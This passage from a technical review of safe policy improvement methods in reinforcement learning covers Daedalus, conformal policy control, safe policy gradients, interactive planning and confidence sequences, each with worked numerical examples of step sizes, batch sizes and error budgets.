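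Larger steps have a larger σ, so the predicted bound limits the step size without a separate rule. In the two-action example, with a floor of 0.40 and 1,000 test trajectories, the predicted bound is 0.390 for a step of 0.01, 0.419 for 0.1, 0.388 for 0.2 and below zero for 0.3. If its training estimates were accurate, Daedalus would choose a step of about 0.19, the largest with a predicted bound of at least 0.40. With 10,000 test trajectories it would choose about 0.29.

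Under this rule, a candidate whose predicted bound only just reaches the floor has about an even chance of passing, because its average in the test set is as likely to come out too low as too high. This probably partly explains Thomas's observation that candidates often fail after Daedalus predicts that they will pass. A smaller step of 0.1 would pass about 85% of the time. The rule's larger step isn't necessarily a mistake, because its expected gain (half of 0.094) is slightly more than the smaller step's (85% of 0.05). But under a lifetime budget, the extra failures use up error probability that later candidates need.

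#### Mixing with the initial policy

To keep early candidates close to the initial policy, one version of Daedalus considers only mixtures of a new policy and the initial one:

mixed probability = λ × new probability + (1 − λ) × initial probability

The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. In the two-action example, the step is at most λ/2, which keeps the average squared weight at or below (1 + λ²)²⁰. Rare actions get less protection, since even with λ = 0.1, an action's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.109, nearly an elevenfold increase.

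Daedalus sets λ by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For each value of λ, it sets one part aside, finds the best mixed policy on the rest, and scores that policy on the part it set aside. It repeats this for every part, then uses the λ with the highest average score. After the first 50 trajectories, the training set has only ten trajectories, so Daedalus scores each policy on two.

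Mixing helped most with the concentration inequality. It let Thomas and colleagues get a safe improvement from 400 Mountain Car trajectories instead of 900. The saving may be smaller than 500 trajectories, because the results they plotted without mixing were only for 50, 200, 900 and 5,000. With 50 trajectories on the gridworld, Thomas found that only the bootstrap with mixing changed the policy.

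Mixing can hurt performance when there is more data. On the gridworld with 700 trajectories, it slightly lowered the performance of policies chosen with the bootstrap, and Thomas saw the same pattern on Mountain Car and the advertising website. He suggests that cross-validation sometimes excludes good policies when there is enough data to choose among them. Daedalus therefore stops mixing once the first candidate passes, and from then on only the predicted bound limits how far the policy can change. Thomas and colleagues also tried mixing throughout the run, but this took much longer and brought little improvement.

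Theocharous and colleagues showed the same trade-off on a bank's website with 12 possible offers. They used 250,000 visits from a random policy to evaluate a new policy that showed its top-ranked offer with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picked one of the other 11. A larger ε made the new policy easier to evaluate but also worse. With ε = 0.1, the average squared weight is 9.7 for one visit and 95 for two. With ε = 0.5, it is 3.3 for one visit and 11 for two, but half of the visitors see an offer that the policy ranks lower. They advise using the same ε for both policies in a comparison, since otherwise the result partly reflects how close each policy is to the random one.

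### Calibrating the departure from a safe policy

Daedalus chooses a step and then tests the resulting policy, which may fail the test. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the data to decide how large a step to allow. If the data do not support a large change, the method deploys a smaller one.

The method needs a safe policy whose risk the user already accepts and an improved policy, which can come from any learning algorithm. Risk means expected loss, where the loss might be 1 when an action breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. The user chooses a tolerance α, and the method looks for the largest departure from the safe policy that keeps the risk within α.

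A cap c controls how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. The method gives each action the smaller of its probability under the improved policy and c times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the safe policy picks B with probability 0.1 while the improved policy picks it with probability 0.8. With c = 2, both actions get the value 0.2, so the new policy picks each half the time. With c = 8, the new policy matches the improved policy, and with c at about 0.22 it matches the safe one.

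If A breaks the constraint 5% of the time and B 30% of the time, a tolerance of 0.15 allows B with a probability of up to 0.4, and c can be about 1.33. In practice, nobody knows these rates, so the method estimates the risk from actions that the safe policy and earlier policies have taken, reweighted to match each possible value of c. It adds one imaginary action with the worst possible loss to allow for the next action, whose loss is unknown. It then raises c from the smallest value until the estimated risk exceeds α, and uses the last value before that.

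The imaginary action makes large departures harder to justify. With 100 equally weighted observations and a worst loss of 1, it adds about 1 percentage point to the estimated risk. If it has ten times the weight of the average observation, it adds about 9 points, even if no observed action broke the constraint.

The direction of the search also matters because risk may not rise steadily with c. If the method took the largest c with an acceptable estimate, it would tend to pick values whose risk it had underestimated by chance, a problem decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

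To use the resulting policy, the system draws an action from the improved policy and sometimes rejects it and redraws, more often when the action's probability is far above the cap. The operator can therefore change the tolerance without retraining. An advertising company couldn't apply this to whole trajectories, because it can't redraw ten visits after a visitor has made them. It would have to cap each decision separately, and the weights would still multiply from one visit to the next.

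#### Experiments with the cap

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues trained prediction models on three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The learner started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time, favoring those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers designed the constraint so that these records were also the most likely to violate it. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method kept violations at the target level while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap, perhaps because records that violated the constraint had noisier measurements and so were less useful for training.

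A harder experiment used a small language model with 14 million parameters to improve sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. The cap limited this share, and the sequences still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no cap, but they allow more than half of the sequences to be invalid. That many invalid sequences would be acceptable in a computer search, where each one wastes only one evaluation, but not in most uses that affect people.

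The researchers also added the cap to a standard method for optimising an unknown function under unknown constraints. With a tolerance of 0.4, violations stayed well below the target at all three settings they tried, while the standard method alone exceeded it. Results with the cap were as good or better.

#### Does the guarantee cover repeated updates?

For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the expected loss in each round to

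α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

Here ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one observation were replaced. It is not the bank's exploration rate. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The limit holds in every round, even though earlier results determined which policies produced the data. The guarantee covers repeated updates in the sense that the tolerance doesn't have to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

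Prinster and colleagues' guarantee limits the average risk over all the datasets the company might have collected, so it does not limit the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy. Suppose that in each round the method has a 20% chance of deploying a policy with a risk of 0.6, and otherwise deploys one with a risk of 0.1. The average risk is 0.2, so every round meets a tolerance of 0.2. But if the rounds are independent, the chance of deploying an unsafe policy at least once in ten rounds is 89%. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this difference from Thomas's methods, which limit the probability that a deployed policy is unsafe. Their experiments measured average violation rates, so they provide no evidence about lifetime risk.

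The proof also assumes exact weights, but computing them would require considering every order in which the observations could have arrived. That is impractical, so the researchers treat past data as if they came from a single mixture of all earlier policies and estimate the largest weight from a sample. The good results suggest the approximation works in these cases, but the theorem does not cover it.

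A company could turn the average guarantee into a lifetime guarantee by choosing a much smaller α. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a policy's risk is at least 0.2 is at most its average risk divided by 0.2. To keep the chance of ever deploying such a policy below 0.05 over 20 rounds, α would have to be 0.0005, even ignoring the ε term. The safe policy would also need a risk that low. With equal weights, the imaginary action alone would exceed this tolerance unless the company had at least 1,999 observations without a violation.

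## Can step size and batch size be chosen together?

Daedalus first chooses a candidate policy, then uses most of its data to test whether that policy is safe. Other methods replace the test with a proof that a small enough change in the right direction must improve the policy. The proof gives a formula for the guaranteed gain that includes both the step size and the batch size, so an algorithm can choose the two together.

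### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford published the best-known early method of this kind in 2002. Their algorithm estimates which action is best in each situation if the current policy takes over afterwards. The *greedy policy* always takes those actions. Adopting it at once is risky, because it may lead to situations that the current policy rarely reaches and that the estimates barely cover. Conservative policy iteration therefore moves only a fraction λ of the way:

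new policy = λ × greedy policy + (1 − λ) × current policy

Daedalus uses a similar mixture for its early candidates and sets λ by cross-validation. Kakade and Langford derive λ from a bound. Let A be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the current policy's, in the situations that the current policy visits. The expected gain grows in proportion to λA, while the possible harm from unfamiliar situations grows in proportion to λ². A good guarantee comes from

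λ = (1 − γ)A / 4R

where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Average reward per action then rises by at least A²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, λ is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The new policy follows the greedy one in only one decision out of 400.

The algorithm also has to estimate A. Suppose each trajectory yields one measurement between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 6,600 trajectories to estimate an advantage of 0.1 to within a third of its value at 95% confidence. The gridworld runs described earlier had only 1,400, too few for even one update.

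The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update in the whole run improves the policy. Each update gains at least a fixed amount and performance has a maximum, so Kakade and Langford can bound the number of updates in advance and divide δ among them.

### Maximising the guaranteed gain per trajectory

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) derived a bound of this type for *policy gradient* methods in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, extending their 2017 result for one family of policies. These methods describe a policy by a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The gradient points in the direction in which small parameter changes raise performance fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. The algorithm estimates the gradient from the running policy's own trajectories, so it needs no importance weights. It then moves the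 parameters by a learning rate η times the estimate.

Suppose first that the algorithm knows the exact gradient, of length G. The guaranteed gain is

ηG² − (L/2)η²G²

The first term is what the gain would be if performance kept rising at its current rate. The second term allows for curvature, since L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change. The expression is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals G²/2L.

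In practice the algorithm has an estimate of length g from β trajectories. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate lies within e/√β of the true gradient. At worst the whole error works against the update, and the guarantee becomes

ηg(g − e/√β) − (L/2)η²g²

For a fixed batch, the best learning rate is

η = (1/L) × (1 − e/(g√β))

If the batch size β is no larger than e²/g², the error could be as large as the estimate itself, and the policy should stay as it is. Above that size, a larger batch always raises the guaranteed gain, so maximising that gain alone would make the batch grow without limit. Papini and his co-authors therefore divide the guaranteed gain by β and maximise the gain per trajectory.

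The solution takes two lines. Let x = e/(g√β), the possible error as a share of the estimate. At the best learning rate the gain is g²(1 − x)²/2L, and 1/β is x²g²/e², so the gain per trajectory is proportional to x²(1 − x)². This is largest at x = 1/2, which gives

η = 1/(2L) and β = 4e²/g²

The learning rate is constant, at half the value it would have with an exact gradient. The algorithm collects data until the possible error is half the length g of the estimated gradient, and the guaranteed gain is then g²/(8L).

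The next table compares other batch sizes, each with its own best learning rate.

| Batch size, in multiples of e²/g² | Learning rate, in multiples of 1/L | Guaranteed gain, compared with an exact gradient | Gain per trajectory, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 9% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 44% | 79% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 81% | 13% |

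Halving the best batch costs more than doubling it, so an operator who is unsure of e should lean towards larger batches.

Updates become rarer as the policy improves. When the gradient halves, the step, η times g, also halves. The batch size quadruples and the guaranteed gain per update falls to a quarter, so the guaranteed gain per trajectory falls to a sixteenth. Near a smooth peak, the remaining performance gap is proportional to the square of the gradient. Each update then closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, but each halving of the gap takes about twice as much data as the one before.

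### The constants behind the proof

The operator has to supply L and e, and both can be far too cautious.

For L, the proof requires a policy that keeps some randomness. Papini and colleagues cover two common families: Gaussian policies, which draw a continuous action from a normal distribution, and softmax policies, which give each of a finite set of actions a probability based on a score. The environment itself can be irregular as long as rewards are bounded, because a random policy averages over sudden jumps. As the policy approaches a fixed choice of action, however, L grows without limit. The journal version, *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022), adopts a smaller constant that Yuan and colleagues had found. For softmax policies it is

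L = 6M²R / (τ²(1 − γ)²)

where M limits the size of the features that describe a situation and action, and τ sets how random the policy is.

The two-action example from the previous section shows how cautious this is. A policy makes 20 choices per episode, picks A half the time, and gains 0.005 in performance for every 0.01 added to the probability of A. As a softmax policy, it has one parameter and a gradient of length 0.125. Returns are at most 1, so R can be set to 0.05 per choice. With M and τ equal to 1, and γ = 0.95 to represent episodes of about 20 choices, L is 120 (the 2019 formula gives 3,160). The first update then raises the probability of A from 0.5 to only 0.50013, although tested steps of about 0.1 were best in that example. Performance curves so little here that L = 0.05 would also be valid, and one update would then raise the probability to about 0.78.

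An operator can estimate L from data, as Papini and colleagues suggest, but then loses the formal guarantee.

For e, the simplest choice comes from Chebyshev's inequality:

e = ν/√δ

where ν² is a limit on the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory. In the two-action example the true variance is about 1.25, so at δ = 0.05 the batch is 6,400 trajectories. The general worst-case argument for softmax policies, with returns of up to 1, allows a variance of 80 and demands about 410,000.

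Choosing the batch size is also circular, because the right size depends on g, which the algorithm computes from the batch. The algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), adds one trajectory at a time and stops as soon as β reaches 4e²/g². But the error bound holds for a batch size fixed in advance, and this rule tends to stop when the estimated gradient happens to be longer than the true one. Papini (2020) concedes in *Safe Policy Optimization* that a rigorous proof needs a more careful argument and perhaps a smaller error allowance at each check. The 2022 paper addresses this problem in the design of its final algorithm.

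An operator can avoid this problem by using the previous gradient to set the next batch size, an option that Papini mentions. After the batch is collected, the fixed-batch formula gives a valid learning rate whatever the new gradient estimate is. If the estimate is too small, the learning rate is zero and the policy stays unchanged.

### What the simulations showed

Papini tested the algorithm on a standard control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which a controller keeps a moving point near zero without using large actions. The simplest version has one parameter, and its best value is −0.58. Papini ran each method five times for ten million episodes of ten actions, with the parameter starting at 0.

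SPG needed batches on the order of 10,000 trajectories and still converged slowly, even with only one parameter to learn. The 2017 algorithm was faster, probably because it uses a Bernstein inequality. A "semi-safe" variant, which assumes that the estimated gradient is normally distributed, came close to the best value. It used smaller batches early on, so it made more updates. Papini also calculated the true performance of every policy in each run, and it rose steadily for all three methods.

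In a second version with three parameters, performance oscillated when an ordinary policy gradient method used a learning rate of 1.3. The semi-safe variant prevented this. But the ordinary method also improved steadily with a learning rate of 0.13 and a fixed batch of 100, and it converged much faster than the semi-safe variant. A well-chosen learning rate was therefore enough for steady improvement here, and the cautious batches mostly added delay. However, nobody can tell beforehand that 0.13 is safe and 1.3 is not.

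Papini accepts this and describes the guarantees more as a theoretical certificate for policy gradient methods than as a practical tool. Trust region policy optimization, a popular algorithm from 2015, instead approximates a similar bound, which makes it efficient but removes the guarantee. PPO, the method that fluctuated without a safety test in the driving experiments, is a further approximation of the same idea.

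### From one update to a whole run

SPG guarantees that each individual update improves the policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Splitting a lifetime failure budget of Δ evenly over K updates gives each update a failure probability of δ = Δ/K.

Under Chebyshev's inequality, e² is proportional to 1/δ, and the batch becomes

β = 4ν²K / (Δg²)

Every update needs K times as much data as a single update would on its own, so the whole run needs K² times as much. With a logarithmic bound, the batch grows only roughly in proportion to ln(K/Δ). The next table gives the batch for the first update in the two-action example, at δ = 0.05 and at the level needed for a hundred updates with Δ = 0.05.

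| Error bound | One update (δ = 0.05) | One of a hundred (δ = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, worst-case variance | 410,000 | 41,000,000 |
| Chebyshev, true variance | 6,400 | 640,000 |
| Hoeffding | 189,000 | 425,000 |
| Bernstein, true variance | 2,760 | 6,200 |
| Normal approximation | 1,230 | 3,880 |

Hoeffding's inequality does poorly at first because a single trajectory's estimate can range from −10 to 10, but it does better than Chebyshev's by the hundredth share. Bernstein's inequality does well in both columns, but it needs a reliable upper bound on the variance, or an estimate of the variance with a margin for error.

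Suppose a company has ten million trajectories, each update needs 34,000 of them at δ = 0.05, and the gradient stays the same length. A per-update guarantee allows about 295 updates. A lifetime guarantee allows about 114 with a logarithmic bound and only 17 with Chebyshev's. If the company doesn't know K and uses the shares 1/(j(j + 1)) described earlier, a hundred updates under Chebyshev's inequality need 34 times as many trajectories as they would with equal shares.

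This kind of lifetime guarantee is stronger than one with a fixed floor because it compares each policy with the previous one, as a rising floor does. The short step also limits the damage from a failure. If the true gradient has the same length as the estimate but points in the opposite direction, the update loses at most 5g²/8L, five times the guaranteed gain. When a test in Daedalus wrongly approves a candidate, the loss has no such limit, because the candidate may be far below the floor.

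### When other agents react to the new policy

A self-driving car that accelerates will change how pedestrians behave, so data gathered under its old plan may be of little use for predicting their behaviour under a new one. Importance weights can't correct for this if the plan is a fixed sequence of controls, because the car never takes the new plan's actions while following the old one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how much the pedestrians' behaviour can change when the plan changes.

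Their method works in episodes:

1. Run the current plan n times. In each run, record the largest distance between where a pedestrian was and where a fixed prediction placed them.
2. Take a high percentile of these distances, q.
3. Add an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction to the next plan. The result is the new safety radius, r.
4. Find the cheapest plan that stays safe wherever the pedestrian goes within distance r of the predicted path.

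The allowance in step 3 depends on how much the plan changes, but the algorithm only finds the plan in step 4. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by assuming a known number κ, below 1, such that changing the radius by one metre moves the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres. The new radius must then satisfy

new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − old r|

If q is no larger than the old radius, the smallest solution is

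new r = (q + κ × old r) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the old radius is 2 metres and q is 1 metre. If pedestrians ignored the car, κ would be 0 and the radius could shrink to 1 metre in one step. The step gets smaller as pedestrians react more strongly: the radius shrinks to 1.2 metres with κ = 0.25, and to about 1.38 metres with κ = 0.6. If q exceeds the old radius, the new radius has to be larger than q. For example, with an old radius of 1 metre, a q of 1.2 metres and κ = 0.6, the new radius is 1.5 metres.

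κ plays the same role as L does for policy gradients, and it can be just as pessimistic because the general formula multiplies sensitivities over the length of the plan. If small differences in a pedestrian's position can grow by 10% at each moment, they can grow 117-fold over 50 moments. An operator can estimate these sensitivities from data, but the strict guarantee then depends on the estimate.

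#### A minimum batch

The method allows a plan to break its safety constraint in a share α of runs, for example 10%. A plan counts as unsafe if it breaks the constraint more often than that, and δ limits the chance that the calibration data make an unsafe plan look safe. To achieve this, the method doesn't use the 90th percentile in step 2. It replaces α by the smaller number

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

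With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.061, so q is roughly the 94th percentile. The number has to be positive, which sets a minimum batch:

n > ln(1/δ) / 2α²

For α = 0.1, the minimum is about 150 runs at δ = 0.05 and about 380 at δ = 0.0005. The minimum is proportional to 1/α², so allowing failures in only 1% of runs (α = 0.01) would raise it to about 15,000 at δ = 0.05.

These minimums come from the formula, not the problem itself. If q is the largest of n distances, it falls below the true 90th percentile with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, which is less than 0.05 with at least 29 runs and less than 0.0005 with at least 73. A company with few runs could use this exact calculation, though the largest distance may give a wide radius.

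The safety guarantee is again per update. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add up the errors of successive episodes only in their results on convergence and improving performance. The union bound extends the safety guarantee to the whole sequence of updates in the same way, with only a slightly higher percentile for q. Over 100 updates, Δ = 0.05 requires δ = 0.0005 per update, and with 1,000 runs per episode that moves q from about the 94th percentile to the 96th. Even then, each plan may break its constraint in 10% of runs, which is up to 100 violations per episode on average.

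#### Simulated pedestrians and drones

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per episode and δ = 0.05, the radius shrank from a cautious starting value and settled near 0.78. Costs fell, and the pedestrian stayed within the radius in at least the required 90% of runs. In a version that recalibrated after each episode but left out the allowance for reactions, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the radius in the early episodes. The simulation ran through at least 19 updates, for which the summed error is 0.95, so the results with the allowance were much better than the guarantee for the run as a whole.

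The other simulation had one drone flying among five others, with 200 runs per episode. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and about 1.02 after five, while the drone's total reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The researchers' proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3, but this simulation used κ = 0.6. None of the methods caused a collision, even the one without the allowance, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a less cautious plan, but it provides no evidence that the allowance made the drones safer.

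The researchers calculated a separate 90% limit for each of the five drones and used the largest as the radius. Each drone therefore stays within the radius at least 90% of the time, but all five together might do so only half the time. Recording the largest deviation among the five drones in each run and taking a single percentile of those values would fix this without extra data. A lifetime guarantee would need more data, because the formula requires at least 380 runs at δ = 0.0005 and there were only 200.

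## Can a system test often without paying for every test?

Each test uses part of the lifetime budget Δ, but collecting trajectories does not. A company can therefore check for improvements often and still use little of the budget if it skips tests that will probably fail, spaces the remaining tests further apart as data accumulate, or uses a bound that stays valid however often the company checks it. Each method works only if the company's use of its test data meets a certain condition.

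### Skipping tests that will probably fail

Daedalus tests a candidate in every round, even one predicted to fail. A company with a lifetime budget should skip those tests. It can do so by adding one instruction to the procedure that Thomas and colleagues published: if the predicted bound is below the floor, go to the next round without a test.

A skipped test adds no term to the union bound as long as the decision to skip it doesn't depend on the test data. Until a candidate passes, the training data then determine which rounds include a test, just as they determine the candidates. If those are rounds 6, 11 and 19, the union bound has three terms instead of nineteen. But if the company computes the candidate's bound on the test set every round, and counts it as a test only when the result looks promising, it has run nineteen tests.

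Skipping tests helps most when the company doesn't know how many it will run and gives test number j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) of the budget. If it tests in each of the first ten rounds, the test in round ten gets 1/110 of the budget. If it skips the first nine rounds, the test in round ten is its first, so it gets half the budget and, under Hoeffding's inequality, needs 52% less data.

The prediction can be badly wrong, because the training set is only a quarter the size of the test set. Suppose weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, with 250 training and 1,000 test trajectories. At δ = 0.05, a t-test subtracts about 0.026 from the mean return. A candidate whose true performance is 0.04 above the floor would pass the test about 81% of the time, but the system would wrongly rule it out from the training data about a third of the time. A candidate exactly at the floor would be tested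 about a fifth of the time.

The company can also use training data to choose among several candidates. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests them all instead. Its learner can abstain where it is unsure, and the candidate then follows the existing policy. A bonus for abstaining controls how often this happens, so k bonuses produce k candidates. Each is tested on the same test set at level δ/k. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the normal cut-off rises from 1.64 to 2.58, which makes the penalty 57% larger. Choosing one candidate with the training data avoids that increase, but the company may choose the wrong one.

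#### Tests that never happen can still cost something

If a candidate passes, the company may no longer need the later tests it had planned on the same data, but it can't always reclaim the shares it set aside for them.

Suppose the company plans to test candidate A and, if A fails, to test candidate B on the same trajectories with an allowed error of 0.03. A is safe and passes 90% of the time. B is unsafe, and the data sets on which it would wrongly pass could all be among the 10% on which A fails. In that case the chance of deploying B is the full 0.03, even though B is tested only 10% of the time. If the company reclaimed B's 0.03 whenever A passed, it would count an average risk of only 0.003. If B were tested on new data instead, the chance of deploying it would be at most 0.003.

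Tangri and Calliess therefore count every test that could have followed on the same data, including those that never happen. A test skipped based on the training data does not count, because the system rules it out before anyone looks at the test data.

### Testing each time the data have doubled

Suppose a company collects 12,800 test trajectories. If it tests after every 50, it runs 256 tests. If it tests at 50 and then each time the total doubles, it runs only nine. When Δ = 0.05 is split equally among the tests, this reduction lowers ln(1/δ) from 8.5 to 5.2. Under Hoeffding's formula, each test then needs 39% less data for the same penalty.

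The disadvantage is that a candidate that could pass with 3,300 trajectories has to wait until there are 6,400. The next table includes this delay and covers other growth factors. Its percentages are relative to the data needed when testing every 50 trajectories. The average assumes that the required sample size is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth between tests | Tests | Data needed to pass | Data used, average | Data used, worst case |
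|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 26 | 73% | 82% | 92% |
| 1.5 times | 15 | 67% | 82% | 100% |
| 2 times | 9 | 61% | 88% | 122% |
| 4 times | 5 | 54% | 117% | 216% |

The wait between tests therefore cancels most of the 39% saving. Growth of 25% to 50% between tests does slightly better than doubling, and quadrupling does worse than testing every 50.

Doubling saves much more data with Cantelli's inequality, because the data needed are almost proportional to the number of tests. Going from 256 tests to nine cuts the data needed about 28-fold. Doubling also saves computation, since Daedalus searches for a candidate nine times instead of 256. With the bootstrap, keeping 40 resamples beyond the cut-off takes about 7,200 resamples at the larger δ used for nine tests, compared with about 205,000 at the smaller δ used for 256.

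The company can also skip the earliest tests, which rarely succeed. If it first tests at 800 trajectories and then each time the number of trajectories doubles, it runs five tests, and each needs 46% less data than it would if the company ran 256 tests.

The wait matters more in calendar time. If the advertising website gains 20,000 test trajectories a week, a doubling schedule runs tests after weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A good candidate that appears in week 17 then waits 15 weeks for a test. In Daedalus, a success empties the test set, so the schedule starts again with short gaps.

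The company may test a different candidate each time, but it must fix the test times in advance or derive them from the training data. It must not, for example, bring a test forward because the last one nearly passed. If it wants to use earlier test results to decide when to test, it has to correct for every sample size at which it might have tested.

### A bound that holds at every sample size

A *confidence sequence* lets the company check the results after every trajectory, stop when it likes, or continue past the planned end of the test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value.

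*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) constructs such bounds for policies that have never run. In the method, an imagined sceptic bets money against a claim about the candidate policy.

Suppose returns are 0 or 1, the floor is 0.5, and the candidate is so close to the running policy that every importance weight is about 1. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the candidate's performance is at most 0.5. She stakes 40% of her money on each return, so a return of 1 multiplies her money by 1.4 and a return of 0 multiplies it by 0.6.

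If the claim is true, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so she can't expect to make a profit. Her chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, by *Ville's inequality*. The company can deploy the candidate as soon as she has 20 units, with at most a 0.05 chance of wrongly approving it. For a smaller δ, the target is 1/δ. If the candidate's true performance is 0.7, she reaches 20 units after roughly 40 returns on average.

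With importance weights, each trajectory multiplies her money by

1 + λ × (weighted return − floor)

where λ sets the size of the bet. She may choose λ using earlier trajectories but not the current one. Poor bets delay approval but do not weaken the guarantee. A very large weight can only increase her money when she bets that performance is above the floor, so this test doesn't need a cap on the weights.

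Karampatziakis and his co-authors add a second bet, on the weights themselves, whose true average is always 1. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 observations each, with weights up to 100. The share of sequences in which the bounds had ever missed the true value rose towards the permitted 5% without exceeding it. Without the second bet, that share stayed further below 5%, so the bounds were wider than necessary. A fast approximation processed 500,000 observations in 32 seconds, while exact optimisation of the bets took more than four hours.

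#### How much wider is the bound?

A bound that holds at every sample size has to be wider than one that holds at a single size. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses a formula from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) that makes the difference easy to calculate. For returns between 0 and 1 and weights near 1, the main part of its penalty is

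√(2.13 × V × ℓ) / n, with ℓ = 2 ln(ln V + 1) + ln(1.65/δ)

Here V is roughly the number of trajectories n times the variance of the returns. The corresponding penalty for one planned test is √(2 × V × ln(1/δ)) / n. Allowing unlimited tests increases this penalty mostly through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly.

With 12,800 trajectories, a variance of 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the confidence sequence is about 1.7 times as wide as the bound for one test and needs about 2.8 times as much data to reach the same width. With 1.28 million trajectories, it is still less than 1.8 times as wide.

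Half of 2.13 × ℓ is equivalent to ln(1/δ) in an ordinary test, so it can be compared with the test schedules. It is 8.4, versus 5.2 for nine tests and 8.5 for 256. By this formula, testing after every trajectory loosens the bound about as much as testing every 50 trajectories up to 12,800, but the company never has to stop testing. The nine planned tests give a tighter bound if the company can wait for the sample to double between tests.

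### Deploying when the evidence is strong enough

Karampatziakis and colleagues use confidence sequences for what they call *gated deployment*. The running policy keeps serving users while the candidate waits. After each user, the method updates its bounds on how much better the candidate performs than the running policy. The company deploys the candidate once the lower bound rises above zero and discards it once the upper bound falls below zero. This is a paired test, like the one described earlier, against a rising floor.

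One experiment applied the method to images of handwritten digits, treating recognition as a choice among ten actions with a reward of 1 for the right digit. The candidate policy's average reward was about 0.17 higher than the current policy's. In results averaged over five runs, the 99% confidence lower bound on the improvement rose above zero after 657 images. A company planning a single test at 10,000 images would have kept the worse policy about 15 times as long.

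An ordinary A/B test, which uses both policies on real cases, needed only 440 images, 220 for each policy. Direct rewards usually vary less than weighted ones. But the test used the unproven candidate on half of the images, and those cases would have had worse results if the candidate had been worse. Gated deployment avoids that exposure but needs 217 more images.

The gain of 0.17 was large and each episode had only one decision. The advertising website would need far more data to detect a gain of 0.0007 over ten visits, whichever bound it used.

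Molitor measured how much data early stopping with confidence sequences saves when the size of the gain is unknown. The task was to find the best of ten policies. Molitor calculated the sample size a fixed design would need for a 90% chance of success if the gap between the two best policies were the expected size, then simulated larger gaps. When the true gap was 25% larger than expected, the confidence sequences used about 20% less data than planned. When it was two to three times as large as expected, they used about 60% to 80% less.

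An analyst who knew the true gap could have planned a smaller experiment. The sample needed for a fixed design is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap 25% larger requires about 64% of the original sample, and a gap twice as large requires 25%. The confidence sequences used about 80% and 40% in these two cases. That is about 25% and 60% more data than a perfectly planned experiment, but the analyst did not have to guess the gap correctly.

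Long monitoring depends more on users' behavior staying the same, because a bound built from a year of data may describe a level of performance that no longer exists.

#### Longer episodes

Tangri and Calliess extended this kind of test to episodes with many decisions. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidates in a simulator and tests them on real trajectories from the running policy. In two of their three benchmark tasks, it checked the bound after every 32 new trajectories and stopped testing a candidate after adding 1,024, so a candidate could be checked dozens of times using one share of the budget.

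Dejavu can also reject a candidate before the test ends. It estimates the fastest rate at which the sceptic's money could plausibly grow, and rejects the candidate if the money would not reach the target in time even at that rate. Stopping early uses fewer trajectories but just as much of Δ, because the decision to stop depends on test data. The rule sometimes rejects a good candidate, which delays improvement but does not make the system less safe.

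In these tasks, a policy is safe if its expected cost stays below a limit. Capping the weights is risky because it lowers the estimated cost and can make an unsafe policy look safe. If safety instead meant keeping returns above a floor, the same error would be harmless. Tangri and Calliess assume that the weights never reach the cap, but their own measurements contradict this, since the capped weights averaged 0.80 instead of 1 on a simulated running robot. If they averaged 0.80 at every step, the estimate could understate the cost by up to 20 under the researchers' formula, while the limit was 5.

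Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its permitted rate and earned more reward than the other safe methods. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't fully cover them. A version of Thomas and colleagues' method was also safe but barely improved its policy. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of confidence sequences, because the older method also had to find candidate policies without a simulator.

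### Each new candidate needs its own share

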